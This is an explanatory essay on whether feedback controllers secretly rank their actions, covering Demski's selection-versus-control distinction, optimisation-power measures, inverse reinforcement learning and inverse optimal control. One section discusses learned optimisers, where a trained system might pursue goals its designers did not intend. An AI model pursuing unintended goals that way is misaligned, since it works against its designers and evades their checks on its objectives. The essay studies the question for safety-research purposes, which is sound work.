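# Whether feedback control is a hidden search over actions, or search a kind of control

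## Selection, control and what it would mean to reduce one to the other

To optimise is to bring something to a state that scores well by some standard, such as a short delivery route, a warm room or a missile that meets its target. Some systems that people build to do this generate candidates, evaluate them and keep the better ones. Others steer a single, unrepeatable course of events, usually by sensing how far things have drifted and correcting for it. *Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) calls the first approach selection and the second control. Abram Demski works on agent foundations, the theory of what agents are and how they can reason about a world they belong to, and he thought that using the word "optimisation" for both was leading people to confuse them.

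Two claims threaten the division. According to one, every controller implicitly ranks the actions it could have taken, which would make control a hidden form of search. According to the other, every search is itself a process steered toward good candidates, which would make search a form of control. ("Search" here means selection carried out as a computation or procedure, and the two words are mostly interchangeable.)

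### Trying candidates

Demski's stock example of selection is simulated annealing. Suppose a program is looking for a short route for a van that has to visit fifty towns. It starts with any order of towns, then repeatedly swaps two of them and measures the new route. It keeps the new route if it is shorter, and if it is $\Delta$ kilometres longer, keeps it with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$, where the "temperature" $T$ falls during the run. At $T=10$ the program keeps a route five kilometres longer about 61% of the time; at $T=1$, less than 1% of the time. Accepting longer routes early on lets the search move away from routes that are better only than their near neighbours. Later it rarely accepts a much longer route, so it settles on one. The van drives the route that the program outputs at the end.

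The van stayed parked during the search, and most of Demski's description of selection follows from that. The program can construct any route in the space and get a direct score for it. Trying a bad route doesn't make a good one longer, so earlier trials don't affect later scores. Only the final output matters, and the thousands of rejected routes use only computing time. Demski's most basic selector is a filter, which accepts some items and rejects others in a single pass. He uses natural selection as an example of how much more filtering can achieve when it is repeated.

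### Steering a room

A thermostat controls the temperature of a house that is getting colder while the thermostat works. The lecture notes for the University of Illinois course *ECE 486 Control Systems* introduce the standard vocabulary of control engineering with the thermostat as their first example. The plant is the system under control, here the house. A sensor (the thermometer) measures the quantity that matters, an actuator (the furnace) acts on the plant, and the controller turns sensor signals into actuator signals by a rule called the control law. The temperature set on the dial is the reference, the difference between it and the measured temperature is the error, and an open door is a disturbance.

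In an example from a Pearson control textbook, it is 50°F outside and the thermostat is set to 55°F. At 6 a.m. the setting jumps to 65°F. The furnace runs until the room reaches 65°F, then shuts off. When the room cools to slightly below the setting, the furnace comes on again, and the temperature keeps cycling around 65°F.

This is feedback. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a chapter summary on a control textbook's companion site, defines feedback as a connection between two or more dynamical systems in which each influences the other. The furnace changes the room's temperature, and the room's temperature switches the furnace on and off. Without the second link, the furnace is under open-loop control. It follows a fixed schedule, such as "burn from six to seven", whether the winter is mild or hard.

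A little algebra from the Illinois notes shows what the loop buys. Take a smoother thermostat that sets the furnace's heat to $C$ times the error, and a house that warms by $P$ degrees per unit of heat. Measure temperatures in degrees above the outdoor one, with $R$ for the reference, $Y$ for the room and $D$ for whatever a disturbance adds. Then $Y = PC(R-Y) + D$, and solving for $Y$ gives

$$Y = \frac{PC}{1+PC}\,R + \frac{1}{1+PC}\,D.$$

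With a reference of 15 degrees above the outdoors and $PC=9$, the room settles at 13.5. A door that would by itself cool the room by ten degrees cools it by one. Raise $PC$ to 99 and the room settles at 14.85, while the door costs a tenth of a degree. The control law has no term for the door. It responds to the error, whatever caused it. (Engineers cannot raise $C$ for ever, since a real house answers its furnace with a delay, and FBSwiki lists instability among the drawbacks of feedback.)

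Two more terms are used where control theory overlaps with reinforcement learning, the field in which programs learn to act from rewards. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or action probabilities, for each situation. Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, use "policy" and "controller" for the same object. A cost function scores states and actions, with lower scores better, and the designer usually wants a policy that keeps the total over time small. In the standard case that Vernade and colleagues describe, the designer penalises the squared distance from the target and the squared size of the action, and chooses how much weight each gets.

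A cruder version will do for the house. Suppose each hour's penalty is the square of the room's distance from 65°F at the start of the hour, plus 3 if the furnace burns. The room is at 63°F, so the penalty this hour is 4 + 3 = 7 for burning and only 4 for idling. But suppose an hour's burning would bring the room to 65°F, while an idle hour would let it slip to 61°F. If the furnace is off the next hour either way, that hour's penalty is 0 after burning and 16 after idling, so the totals are 7 and 20. To get the 20, the designer had to predict the result of an action that the controller could have taken but didn't. The designer does this prediction and arithmetic, while the controller on the wall is just a dial and a switch.

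### One flight

Demski's central example of control is a heat-seeking missile, which gets only one flight, whereas a thermostat can run again the next day. The missile must somehow use the readings from its heat sensor to set its fins. Each turn affects both how the flight goes and which turns remain possible a second later. Sensor readings during the flight provide a good deal of information about where to go next, but the full result is available only once the missile can no longer be steered.

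A missile may well carry a world model, meaning information from which the results of different actions can be predicted, at least enough of one to track its target. Demski guessed that any planning inside it runs on explicit formulae, with no trying-out of alternatives, and added that he was not sure about real missiles. The classic guidance law, proportional navigation, does fit his guess: the missile turns at a fixed multiple of the rate at which its line of sight to the target rotates. Richard Ngo (2026), in *On Goal-Models*, uses the same picture. A rocket fixed on a target, he writes, does not calculate how bad it would be to miss in any given direction; it keeps checking whether it is on track and adjusts. (Some controllers do contain a search. A chess program has one game to win and scores a great many moves before it makes each one.)

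### Counting the possibilities

Both kinds of system end up somewhere that chance would rarely have reached, and there is a well-known way to put a number on that. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, starts from a space of possible outcomes and a preference ordering over them. Count the outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, divide by the number of all possible outcomes, and take minus the logarithm to base 2:

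$$\text{optimisation power} = -\log_2 \frac{\text{outcomes at least as good as the result}}{\text{all possible outcomes}}.$$

In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), someone achieves the second-best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight, or a quarter, are at least that good, so the result scores 2 bits. The best outcome would have scored 3 bits and the worst 0. In an earlier post, *Optimization* (2008), Yudkowsky noted that 20 bits is enough to hit a one-in-a-million target. The score depends only on the result, so an exhaustive search that takes a century scores as well as a flash of insight. Yudkowsky reserved the word "intelligence" for efficient optimisation, meaning optimisation power relative to the resources used.

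For a selector, the denominator of the fraction can be read off directly. The route program works on a definite set of routes, each with a definite length, so its answer can be compared with a route drawn at random. The count still depends partly on how the programmer set up the problem. Adding eight hopeless candidates to the eight above raises the second-best candidate's score to 3 bits. But the selector's search space settles which candidates to count.

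The thermostat's score on this measure depends on what we assume could have happened, even when the room is the same. Suppose the room is at 66°F, the setting is 65°F, and closer is better. In whole degrees, three outcomes (64, 65 and 66) are at least as good as the actual one. If the possible temperatures run from 50 to 81, there are thirty-two of them and the thermostat scores about 3.4 bits. If they run from 60 to 67, because nothing else was likely that morning, it scores 1.4. If they run from 0 to 127, it scores 5.4. Weighting the outcomes by probability, as *Towards Measures of Optimisation* does, means choosing a default, an account of what would have happened otherwise. If the default is that the furnace was off all morning, the room would have drifted toward 50°F, the chance of landing between 64 and 66 would have been close to nil, and the score would be much higher.

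Demski objects that a controller takes one path, so its target is small only "with respect to a space of counterfactual possibilities", which somebody has to specify. The unoptimised baseline is also unclear, and the preference ordering often is too, because a controller need not represent one. An observer must infer the ordering, or choose one and measure relative to it. One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* thought that finding the right default distribution was more or less the entire problem. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and if a measure reflects that difference only when someone supplies the probabilities, that person has to do the difficult part.

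### The definition Demski was answering

Demski had been bothered by this for a while, but he wrote the post in reply to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). In that paper, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues asked what happens when a training process, which searches over the settings of a neural network, finds a network that is itself an optimiser with its own objective. They defined an optimiser as a system that is "internally searching through a search space" for elements that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". Whether a system qualifies, they said, depends on the algorithm it runs and not on its inputs and outputs. Their counterexample is a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle very well because its designer optimised it, but does no optimisation itself.

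The series version, *Risks from Learned Optimization*, went up on the AI Alignment Forum on 31 May 2019, and Demski's post followed two days later. He was happy for the series' definition to exclude bottle caps, but was concerned that it also excludes thermostats, probably guided missiles, and plants. He describes plants as like very complex thermostats, since plants have no target written down anywhere yet achieve complicated things in complicated surroundings. A learned system of that sort might push the world hard toward something its designers did not want, without any internal search for them to find. Demski wanted the two phenomena studied separately and the safety implications of each worked out, but he did not say Hubinger and colleagues had drawn the line in the wrong place.

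One of the paper's authors endorsed the post in the comments and explained the choice. The author argued that a selector given a very different input will still pick an output that scores well on its objective, while a controller seems more likely to just stop working. The author had "fairly low confidence" in this argument, and conceded that a system might behave coherently across a wide range of inputs without doing any selection. If that is right, a definition based on inner search misses some of the systems that matter, a problem that would not arise if every controller turned out to be a selector underneath.

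### Stating the two claims

A controller with policy $\pi$ takes action $\pi(s)$ in situation $s$, where $A(s)$ is the set of available actions. Control is hidden selection if two conditions hold for every such controller. First, there is a score $q(s,a)$ for each action in $A(s)$, including the untaken ones, such that $\pi(s)$ has the best score. Second, this ranking is in some sense the controller's own rather than one an observer made up.

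The claim that selection is a kind of control means that every search can be described as a controller driving its plant toward states that contain a good candidate. In this description, the plant is the search's current state (the candidate it holds and the scores so far), each new score is a measurement, and each choice of what to try next is an action.

On both reduction claims, there is only one kind of process, and this holds for every controller and every search. A chess program that ranks its moves therefore does not establish the first claim, and a search that steers its own trials does not establish the second. The claims also differ from the common observation that search and control turn up inside one another. An engineer may try forty thermostat designs before settling on one, but that does not make the thermostat a search. A forum comment, *I used to define "agent" as "both a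 searcher and a controller"*, says that evolution searches by iterated control while humans control by iterated search. That may well be true, but such layered systems still contain two kinds of process.

Much of the above depends on what "in some sense the controller's own" means. It could mean at least three things, and the thermostat can illustrate each.

The weakest kind of reduction is behavioural, meaning that the system acts as a system of the other kind would, whatever happens inside it. For example, a box might score "furnace on" and "furnace off" every second and pick the better. If it would switch the furnace at exactly the moments the thermostat does, in every situation, the thermostat reduces to a ranker in this sense. The box needs to know whether the furnace is on as well as the temperature, because a room at 64.8°F may be warming with the furnace on or cooling with it off,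 and the thermostat leaves the furnace as it is in both cases. Matching behaviour is limited evidence. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), which separates behavioural from mechanistic definitions of having a goal, argues that such a match indicates how well a formal model fits the system it is modelling.

A reduction of information makes a stronger claim, that the information the other kind of system would need can be recovered from this one. To rank its two actions on the cold morning above, a ranker would need the forecasts, 65°F after an hour of burning and 61°F after an idle hour, and something like the costs of 7 and 20. The claim is that an analyst who could test the thermostat as much as they liked could work out such figures, even if the thermostat doesn't use them. The 65°F is easy to recover because it is on the dial. The 61°F needs closer attention because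 it is the forecast for an hour that never happened.

A reduction can also be about mechanism, claiming that a system of one kind carries out the steps of the other. An old mechanical thermostat contains a coil of two bonded metals that bends as it cools and tips a switch. For the thermostat to be a selector in this sense, some part of that process must amount to evaluating "on", evaluating "off" and comparing the two. Comparing the room's temperature with the dial setting is not enough, because it does not compare the two actions.

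The claim that search is a kind of control can be read in the same ways, with the thermostat now as the model to match. It could mean that the route program's sequence of trial routes resembles the path of something being steered. It could mean that the sequence contains the information a controller would need, which is the current state of the search and how a given change would affect it. Or it could mean that the program actually runs a loop in which it measures, computes a correction and applies it.

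A system that carries out the steps of ranking will also behave like a ranker, so a reduction of mechanism implies a reduction of behaviour. The converse doesn't hold, because a long enough table of situations and actions could copy a ranker's every move without evaluating anything. Which sense matters depends on what the reduction is for. Hubinger and colleagues defined an optimiser by its internal workings, so only a reduction of mechanism would make the thermostat one. A reduction of behaviour is enough for someone who just wants to predict the furnace. The problem with Yudkowsky's measure calls for a reduction of information, because if the untaken actions and their results could be read out of the controller, nobody would have to choose between 1.4 bits and 5.4.

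## Treating a controller as if it ranked its possible actions

A box that scores "on" and "off" and picks the higher-scoring one can copy a thermostat, and someone can build it without knowing how the thermostat works inside. The scores can come from the action-value function, a standard tool of reinforcement learning that measures how good it is to take an action once and then return to the usual policy.

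Reinforcement learning usually counts rewards, which are costs with the sign reversed. Write $r(s,a)$ for the reward for taking action $a$ in situation $s$, $P(s'\mid s,a)$ for the probability that situation $s'$ comes next, and $\gamma$ for a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. If $V^\pi(s)$ is the discounted total that a policy $\pi$ can expect to collect from $s$ onwards, the action value is

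$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^\pi(s').$$

The totals of 7 and 20 for the cold house were action values of this sort, expressed as costs and cut off after two hours. They came from burning or idling once, then leaving the furnace off. If a policy's own action has the highest value in every situation, the policy is optimal for $r$, meaning that no other policy yields more reward.

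### A reward that fits any policy

Suppose the reward is 1 if the action is the one the policy $\pi$ would take, and 0 otherwise. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, always following $\pi$ gives a total discounted reward of $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$. Taking a different action first and then following $\pi$ gives 9, because the first reward is 0. In every situation, the policy's action therefore gives a total exactly 1 higher than any alternative, so $\pi$ is optimal.

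This calculation doesn't depend on $P$ or on what $\pi$ does. A thermostat wired backwards, so that it runs the furnace when the house is hot and shuts it off when the house is cold, also gets 10 for each of its actions and 9 for the alternative. So every controller meets the first condition for hidden selection, that some score ranks the chosen action highest.

The same trouble appears in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to work out from an agent's behaviour what reward it is maximising. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, set out all the reward functions for which an observed policy is optimal, and named the size of that set, which they called degeneracy, as the key issue. They let the reward depend only on the situation, so it could not pay for obedience directly. That did not help much. As Skanda Vaidyanath's review of the paper, *Inverse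 Reinforcement Learning*, explains, a reward of zero everywhere always fits, because then every policy is optimal. Demanding that the observed policy be the only optimal one rules out zero, but rewards arbitrarily close to zero still pass. (Dividing every reward by a million changes no ranking.)

Ng and Russell chose among the rewards that fit the behaviour by adding heuristics that were reasonable but did not come from the behaviour itself. They looked for the reward that made the best action beat the second best by as much as possible, and they penalised large rewards to favour simpler answers. If the penalty is too heavy, the method selects a reward of zero.

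An observer can learn more from an agent's behaviour when the agent sometimes varies its actions. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) studies agents that also earn a bonus for randomness, weighted by a number $\lambda$. Such an agent takes each action with probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda}$. If it burns fuel nine times as often as it idles, burning has the higher action value by $\lambda \ln 9$, or about $2.2\lambda$, so an observer can rank all the actions instead of identifying only the best one. The observer still can't recover the reward. With 100 situations and two actions, there are 200 unknown rewards, but the policy provides only 100 independent numbers. Cao and colleagues prove that, whatever values are assigned to the situations, some reward reproduces the policy. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026)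 traces the result to the economists Magnac and Thesmar, who had an equivalent in 2002.

The observer has also assumed that the agent randomises in this particular way. Skalse and Abate (2024) call such an assumption a behavioural model in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and note that the standard models of people are certainly wrong to some degree. A thermostat that never varies its response does not randomise at all, so the observer has no choice probabilities from which to infer a ranking.

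### Kalman's question

Control engineers had met this problem much earlier and placed stricter requirements on the cost. In 1964 Rudolf Kalman asked which stabilising feedback laws, meaning laws that bring the error to zero and keep it there, are optimal for a sensible cost. *A Complete Inverse Optimality Study for a Tank-Liquid System* (Karafyllis, Vokos and Krstic, 2024) describes a sensible or "meaningful" cost for a linear plant as the sum of quadratic penalties on the state and the input. Large errors and large inputs are then both heavily penalised, which rules out a cost that only rewards obedience to the feedback law.

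Kalman found that some stabilising laws are optimal in this sense and some are not. For a plant with one input his test uses a quantity called the return difference. Cut the loop where the controller's signal enters the plant, send in a signal of size one, and subtract what comes back round the loop. For the smooth thermostat, the return difference is the $1 + PC$ that divided the effect of the open door. For a plant $\dot x = Ax + Bu$ (the dot means rate of change) under the law $u = -Kx$, the condition is

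$$\left|1 + K(i\omega I - A)^{-1}B\right| \ge 1 \quad \text{at every frequency } \omega.$$

Feedback divides a disturbance by the return difference. If the return difference has a magnitude of at least one at every frequency, the control law never amplifies a disturbance, whether it is a steady draught or one that comes and goes.

Antony Jameson and Eliezer Kreindler took up plants with several inputs in 1973, and let the penalty on the state take either sign. Some laws still fail. An optimal law of this kind requires that the matrix $KB$ have real eigenvalues and a full set of eigenvectors. Picture a puck on a table, with a controller that sets its velocity directly, so that $\dot x = u$. If the law moves the puck toward the centre and sideways in equal measure, the puck spirals in. Here

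$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

$B$ is the identity, and the eigenvalues are $1 \pm i$. The law stabilises the puck, but it is not optimal for any sum of quadratic penalties on position and velocity, whether the position penalty is positive or negative.

Kreindler and Jameson had already shown how to get round this in *Optimality of linear control systems* (1972), by allowing the cost to contain a cross-term, which multiplies the state by the action. Every linear law whose action depends only on the current state is then optimal for some quadratic cost. For the puck, one such cost is $|u + Kx|^2$. Its expansion contains the product $2u^\top Kx$, which can favour going round one way rather than the other. If the cost may also include the rate at which the action changes, the result extends to controllers with internal memory. Grimble's *Optimal control of linear systems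 with crossproduct weighting* (1979) presented the cross-term as a benefit to designers, because the return difference can then enter the unit circle and designers can choose from a wider range of responses.

### One plant and its many costs

The whole pattern appears in the one-dimensional plant $\dot x = x + u$. Without control, the error $x$ grows exponentially, a little like the tilt of a broom balanced on a palm. The law $u = -kx$ changes the equation to $\dot x = (1-k)x$, so any gain $k$ above 1 brings the error back to zero.

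Which of these gains are optimal for a cost of the form $qx^2 + u^2$, added up over all future time? Since $x^2$ changes at the rate $2x(x+u)$, a little algebra gives

$$qx^2 + u^2 = (u+kx)^2 - k\,\frac{d}{dt}x^2, \qquad \text{provided } q = k^2 - 2k.$$

Adding this up from time 0 to time $T$ turns the last term into a difference between the two ends:

$$\int_0^T (qx^2 + u^2)\,dt = k\,x(0)^2 - k\,x(T)^2 + \int_0^T (u+kx)^2\,dt.$$

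If $x$ goes to zero, the middle term disappears. The plant's starting state fixes the first term, and the last term reaches its minimum of zero when $u = -kx$.

A gain of 3 gives $q = 3$. Error and effort both add to the cost, and any input that does not bring $x$ to zero has infinite cost, so the law is the best of all inputs. A gain of 1.5 gives $q = -0.75$, so error lowers the cost. Starting from $x = 1$, the law has a total cost of 1.5. With no input, $x$ grows as $e^t$, and the accumulated cost is about $-20$ after two units of time and falls without limit. The law therefore minimises the cost only among inputs that bring $x$ to zero, and its stability comes from that restriction.

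Kalman's test gives the same result. For this plant, the squared magnitude of the return difference is $(\omega^2 + (k-1)^2)/(\omega^2 + 1)$. If $k$ stabilises the plant, this is at least 1 at every frequency exactly when $k$ is 2 or more. For a steady disturbance, the return difference has magnitude one half at a gain of 1.5 and 2 at a gain of 3, so feedback doubles the effect of the disturbance in the first case and halves it in the second.

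The lower gain of 1.5 is also optimal if the cost can include a cross-term, a product of $u$ and $x$. The cost $(u+kx)^2$ fits any $k$, even one too small to stabilise the plant, because the law $u=-kx$ always makes it zero. A less trivial cost that fits 1.5 is $(u+x)^2 + \tfrac14x^2$, which is zero only when state and action are both zero. *Constrained Controller and Observer Design by Inverse Optimality* (2020) proves more generally that, for linear plants that run in discrete steps, any stabilising law is optimal for some positive-definite quadratic cost. Since $u + x$ is $\dot x$, the cost for 1.5 penalises error and speed, whereas Kalman's form penalises error and effort. An engineer who cared more about smooth motion than about fuel might well choose it, so whether a gain of 1.5 is "sensibly" optimal depends on what the engineer wants to limit.

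Negative penalties do not always mean a bad cost either. In a scalar example, *Turnpike Properties for Exploratory Stochastic Linear-Quadratic Optimal Control with Indefinite Cost Functionals* (2026) uses weights that give the cost $6x^2 + 6xu + u^2$. This is negative for some actions. For example, at $x = 1$ the action $-3$ costs $-3$. On the plant $\dot x = x + u$, the cost equals $(u+2x)^2 + \frac{d}{dt}x^2$. The total cost is therefore never below $-x(0)^2$, and the feedback $u = -2x$ attains this bound without any restriction on the inputs.

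These costs differ in what they penalise and in whether they need a restriction, yet they rank the controller's momentary actions identically. In continuous time, the counterpart of an action value is the cost of an action now plus the rate at which the action changes the remaining cost, $V(x)$. For the gain 1.5:

| Momentary cost | Remaining cost $V(x)$ under the law | Score of action $u$ |
|---|---|---|
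| $u^2 - 0.75x^2$ | $1.5x^2$ | $(u+1.5x)^2$ |
| $(u+x)^2 + 0.25x^2$ | $0.5x^2$ | $(u+1.5x)^2$ |
| $(u+1.5x)^2$ | $0$ | $(u+1.5x)^2$ |

The same happens for any gain $k$ and any number $c$ when the cost is $(u+kx)^2 - c\,\frac{d}{dt}x^2$. The remaining cost is $cx^2$, and its rate of change cancels the last term of the cost, which leaves a score of $(u+kx)^2$.

That score is the squared distance between an action and the one the law prescribes. At $x = 1$ with a gain of 1.5, the law prescribes $u = -1.5$. Doing nothing and setting $u = -3$ both score 2.25, although doing nothing lets the error grow and $u = -3$ shrinks it four times as fast as the law does. Because the ranking restates the law, anyone who knows the law can write the ranking down without knowing what either action would lead to.

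Different costs can yield the same control law even without a cross-term. *Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse Linear Quadratic Regulation* (2026) considers plants with fewer inputs than state variables, such as a cart with a position and a velocity but only one motor. Adding a penalty on position times velocity to the cart's cost contributes half the change in squared position over a run. A matching adjustment to the penalty on the final state cancels the part that depends on the motor. The optimal law stays the same, so no amount of data about the cart's motion can show which cost is right. Casti (1980), in *On the general inverse problem of optimal control theory*, gave the exact conditions under which two costs yield the same law, including for nonlinear plants.

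### Nonlinear plants

The equation for an optimal control law can rarely be solved for real plants. In *Inverse Optimal Feedback and Gain Margins for Unicycle Stabilization*, Kim, Todorovski and Krstić (2025) note that even storing a solution is a problem, because a grid of values for a robot arm with more than three degrees of freedom would not fit on a terabyte drive. Engineers therefore design a controller first and then find a cost function for which it is optimal, an approach that Moylan and Anderson introduced in 1973.

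The usual starting point is a control Lyapunov function, $V(x)$, which is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, where some available input can always decrease it. The controller applies such an input. In the classic method, as Kim and colleagues describe it, the designer takes a stabilising law that decreases $V$ in this way, at least doubles its gain, and obtains a law that minimises a meaningful cost function. The method works for the scalar plant because any gain above 1 stabilises it, and doubling such a gain gives a value above 2, where Kalman's condition holds.

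Kim and colleagues apply the method to parking a unicycle, which cannot move sideways. Their $V$ sums squared distance and two squared angle terms, and for any positive gains the downhill law minimises a cost that penalises distance, misalignment and both inputs. *Global Exponential and Inverse Optimal Stabilization of a 3D Nonholonomic Vehicle* (2026) takes a similar approach to a vehicle in three dimensions. Its proof adds and subtracts the rate of change of $V$ inside the cost, as in the scalar example, and shows that the law has the lowest cost among inputs that bring the state to zero. Karafyllis and colleagues treat a tank of sloshing liquid, whose state is a whole wave shape. *Inverse optimal design of input-to-state stabilizing homogeneous controllers for nonlinear homogeneous systems* (Lu, Lyu and Yu, 2025) adds penalties on the plant's output and on disturbances.

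Optimality for such a cost implies that the control law tolerates some changes in its gain. An ordinary optimal controller still works if its gain is halved or raised without limit, and the unicycle's law tolerates any positive gain because a unicycle does not drift when nobody pedals. On the scalar plant, halving a gain of 3 leaves 1.5, which still stabilises the plant, but halving a gain of 1.5 leaves 0.75, and the error grows. Optimality for an obedience reward guarantees no such tolerance. But a gain margin describes how the loop behaves when a part is weaker than expected, and an engineer can measure it without assuming that the controller ranks anything.

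Nonlinear costs also affect the ranking of the actions below the top one. *Families of Control-Cost-Parametrized Inverse-Optimal Universal Stabilizers* (Krstić and Bhan, 2026) lets the designer choose the penalty on effort, then gives a formula for both the feedback law and the penalty on the state. Take the plant $\dot x = u$ and the law $u = -2x$. With $V = x^2$, the construction can produce this law from a quadratic penalty on effort, giving the cost $2x^2 + \tfrac12u^2$, or from a fourth-power penalty, giving $3x^2 + u^4/(16x^2)$. When $x = 1$, $u = -2$ ranks first under both costs. Doing nothing and pushing twice as hard as the law tie at a score of 2 under the first cost, but score 3 and 11 respectively under the second. Two controllers could therefore rank the untaken actions differently and still always behave the same way. Anything the ranking specifies beyond the law comes from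 the designer's choice of penalty.

### Stones and light rays

A system does not rank its possible actions merely because its behaviour minimizes some cost, since much of physics fits that description. Suppose a one-kilogram stone is thrown straight up at 10 metres per second and, taking gravity as 10, returns to the hand after two seconds. In physics, the action of a path is its kinetic energy minus its potential energy, added up over time. The stone's real path has an action of about $-33$ joule-seconds. Staying in the hand would give 0, and so would going twice as high in the same two seconds. No path between the same endpoints has a lower action than the real one.

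Fermat's principle of least time describes light in a similar way. Light is slower in water than in air, so a ray that travels from a lamp in the air to a coin under water bends at the point on the surface that makes the journey quickest. The reasoning that makes a controller a hidden search over actions would also imply that the stone searched over arcs and the ray searched over routes. Yet Newton's laws give the same arc for the stone from the force at each instant, and the calculation involves no other arc.

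One could argue that a thermostat ranks its actions but a stone does not, because physical paths do not always minimise the action. After more than half a period, the path of a weight on a spring is no longer a minimum, though small changes to it still make almost no difference to the action. Over short enough stretches, however, the path is a true minimum, so this would make the spring a searcher with a short horizon. Another possible difference is that the action needs both endpoints in advance, whereas a feedback law works from the present. But the stone also minimises a quantity that needs no endpoint, the squared difference between its acceleration and gravity's. Its score is zero, exactly as a controller's is under $(u+kx)^2$.

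A better difference is that the furnace could really be on in a warm room. Someone can flip its switch and the rest of the house will respond as usual, whereas the stone has no switch that would make it fall upwards. In that sense, a controller has a set of available actions and the stone does not. But having those actions available does not rank them, and the backwards thermostat has the same switch.

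### What a compact cost can predict

Fitting a cost function can still be worthwhile. Abbeel and Ng (2004) studied *apprenticeship learning*, in which a machine learns a task from an expert's demonstrations. They pointed out that copying an expert driver's path down a motorway would not work, because the traffic is different each time. The machine should instead learn what the driver was trying to achieve. They wrote that reinforcement learning presupposes that the reward is the most "succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Cao and colleagues make a related point, citing the economist Robert Lucas's warning that people's decision rules change when their circumstances do. A record of the old rule will then mislead, but someone who knows the reward may still be able to predict the new rule. The philosopher Daniel Dennett went further and held that having goals means being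 predictable in this way.

A cost function is sometimes a much shorter description of behaviour than a control law, and sometimes no shorter. "Win the game" is far shorter than a table of every move that a chess program would make. For the scalar controller, the cost function and the law each take one number ($q = 3$ and $k = 3$). Preferring short descriptions is also not a complete safeguard against degenerate answers. Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that such answers remain when a reward and a behavioural model are learned together, even if the learner favours the simplest combination.

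Transfer to a new plant is easier to test. Suppose the scalar plant changes to $\dot x = 2x + u$, so the error grows twice as fast. Three cost functions for which a gain of 3 was optimal on the old plant now have different optimal gains. The optimal gain is about 4.65 for $3x^2 + u^2$, about 4.24 for $(u+x)^2 + 4x^2$, and still 3 for $(u+3x)^2$. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) address the general problem that rewards which explain the old behaviour equally well can lead to different policies in the new setting. They propose a rule for choosing a kind of average, which is sensible when the right reward is unknown but does not identify that reward.

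Observing the system on both plants can show which cost, if any, fits its behaviour. Cao and colleagues prove that, for their randomising agents, behaviour in two sufficiently different environments either determines the reward up to a constant or shows that no single reward fits. The scalar controller is a similar case. If its gain moves to 4.65 on the new plant, that is good evidence for $3x^2 + u^2$. If the gain stays at 3, no single cost of the form $qx^2 + u^2$ fits, because $q$ would have to be 3 on the old plant and $-3$ on the new one. If the cost can include a cross-term and the weight on $u^2$ is held at 1, exactly one quadratic cost, $(u+3x)^2$, fits both plants, and it restates the control law.

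A thermostat moved to a draughtier house will switch the furnace at the same temperatures as before, whatever that does to the fuel bill. A heating engineer who visits a month later may well change the settings, and a simple cost function for comfort and fuel could predict the new ones. That function would describe the engineer's choice among thermostat settings.

Some controllers adjust settings that an engineer would otherwise have to choose. Kim and colleagues design an adaptive version of their unicycle controller for wheels that slip by an unknown amount. Its gains rise as long as the vehicle is off its target. A fixed law has no equivalent to these adjustable gains, which serve as running estimates of how much extra command the wheels need.

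## What a controller must know about actions it does not take

The adaptive unicycle's gains carry some information about its wheels. If every good controller carried such information about its plant, an analyst might be able to use it to infer the actions the controller didn't take and their results. For the thermostat on the cold morning, the difficult part would be recovering the forecast of 61°F after an hour without heating. Several theorems seem to guarantee such information, since they state that every good regulator has, or is, a model of what it regulates. How much information each theorem guarantees depends on what "model" means in it.

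### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, use a hunter shooting at a flying pheasant as a typical example of regulation. The hunter's brain is the regulator, with a set $R$ of possible events. The bird, the gun and everything else involved form the regulated system, with a set $S$ of events, which the wind and the angle of flight disturb. A mapping $\psi: R \times S \to Z$ gives the outcome of each pair of events.

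Conant and Ashby define regulation as successful when the entropy of the outcomes,

$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\log p(z),$$

is as low as possible. Entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same, and it grows as the outcomes scatter. Their theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator of a system produces events that a mapping $h: S \to R$ relates to the system's events. Each event in the system then goes with exactly one response.

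The proof is short. Suppose an optimal regulator meets the same system event sometimes with a response that leads to outcome $z_1$, and sometimes with one that leads to $z_2$. Say these outcomes have overall probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, for an entropy of 0.97 bits. Responding a little more often in the way that leads to $z_1$ could make the probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, which lowers the entropy to 0.88 bits, so the regulator was not optimal after all. An optimal regulator can therefore vary its response to an event only among responses with the same outcome. The simplest ones don't vary it at all. (Optimal regulators that do vary it are, in Conant and Ashby's phrase, "unnecessarily complex", and the theorem does not make models of them, whatever the title suggests.)

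By this standard, the thermostat has a model of the house, because "burn below 65°F, otherwise idle" maps temperatures to actions. "Always burn" is also such a mapping, so it counts as a model too. Entropy also doesn't depend on which outcome occurs, so by that measure a controller that holds the house at 50°F all winter regulates as well as one that holds it at 65°F.

Conant and Ashby use a cow to contrast regulation by error, which is how a thermostat works, with regulation by cause. In regulation by error, a centre in the cow's brain generates more heat only after the blood has cooled. But if icy air blows on the skin, the nervous system can sense that cause and raise the blood temperature without the blood having to cool first. They call control by error "primitive and demonstrably inferior" because some variation in the outcome always remains, though they hold that the theorem applies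 to both kinds.

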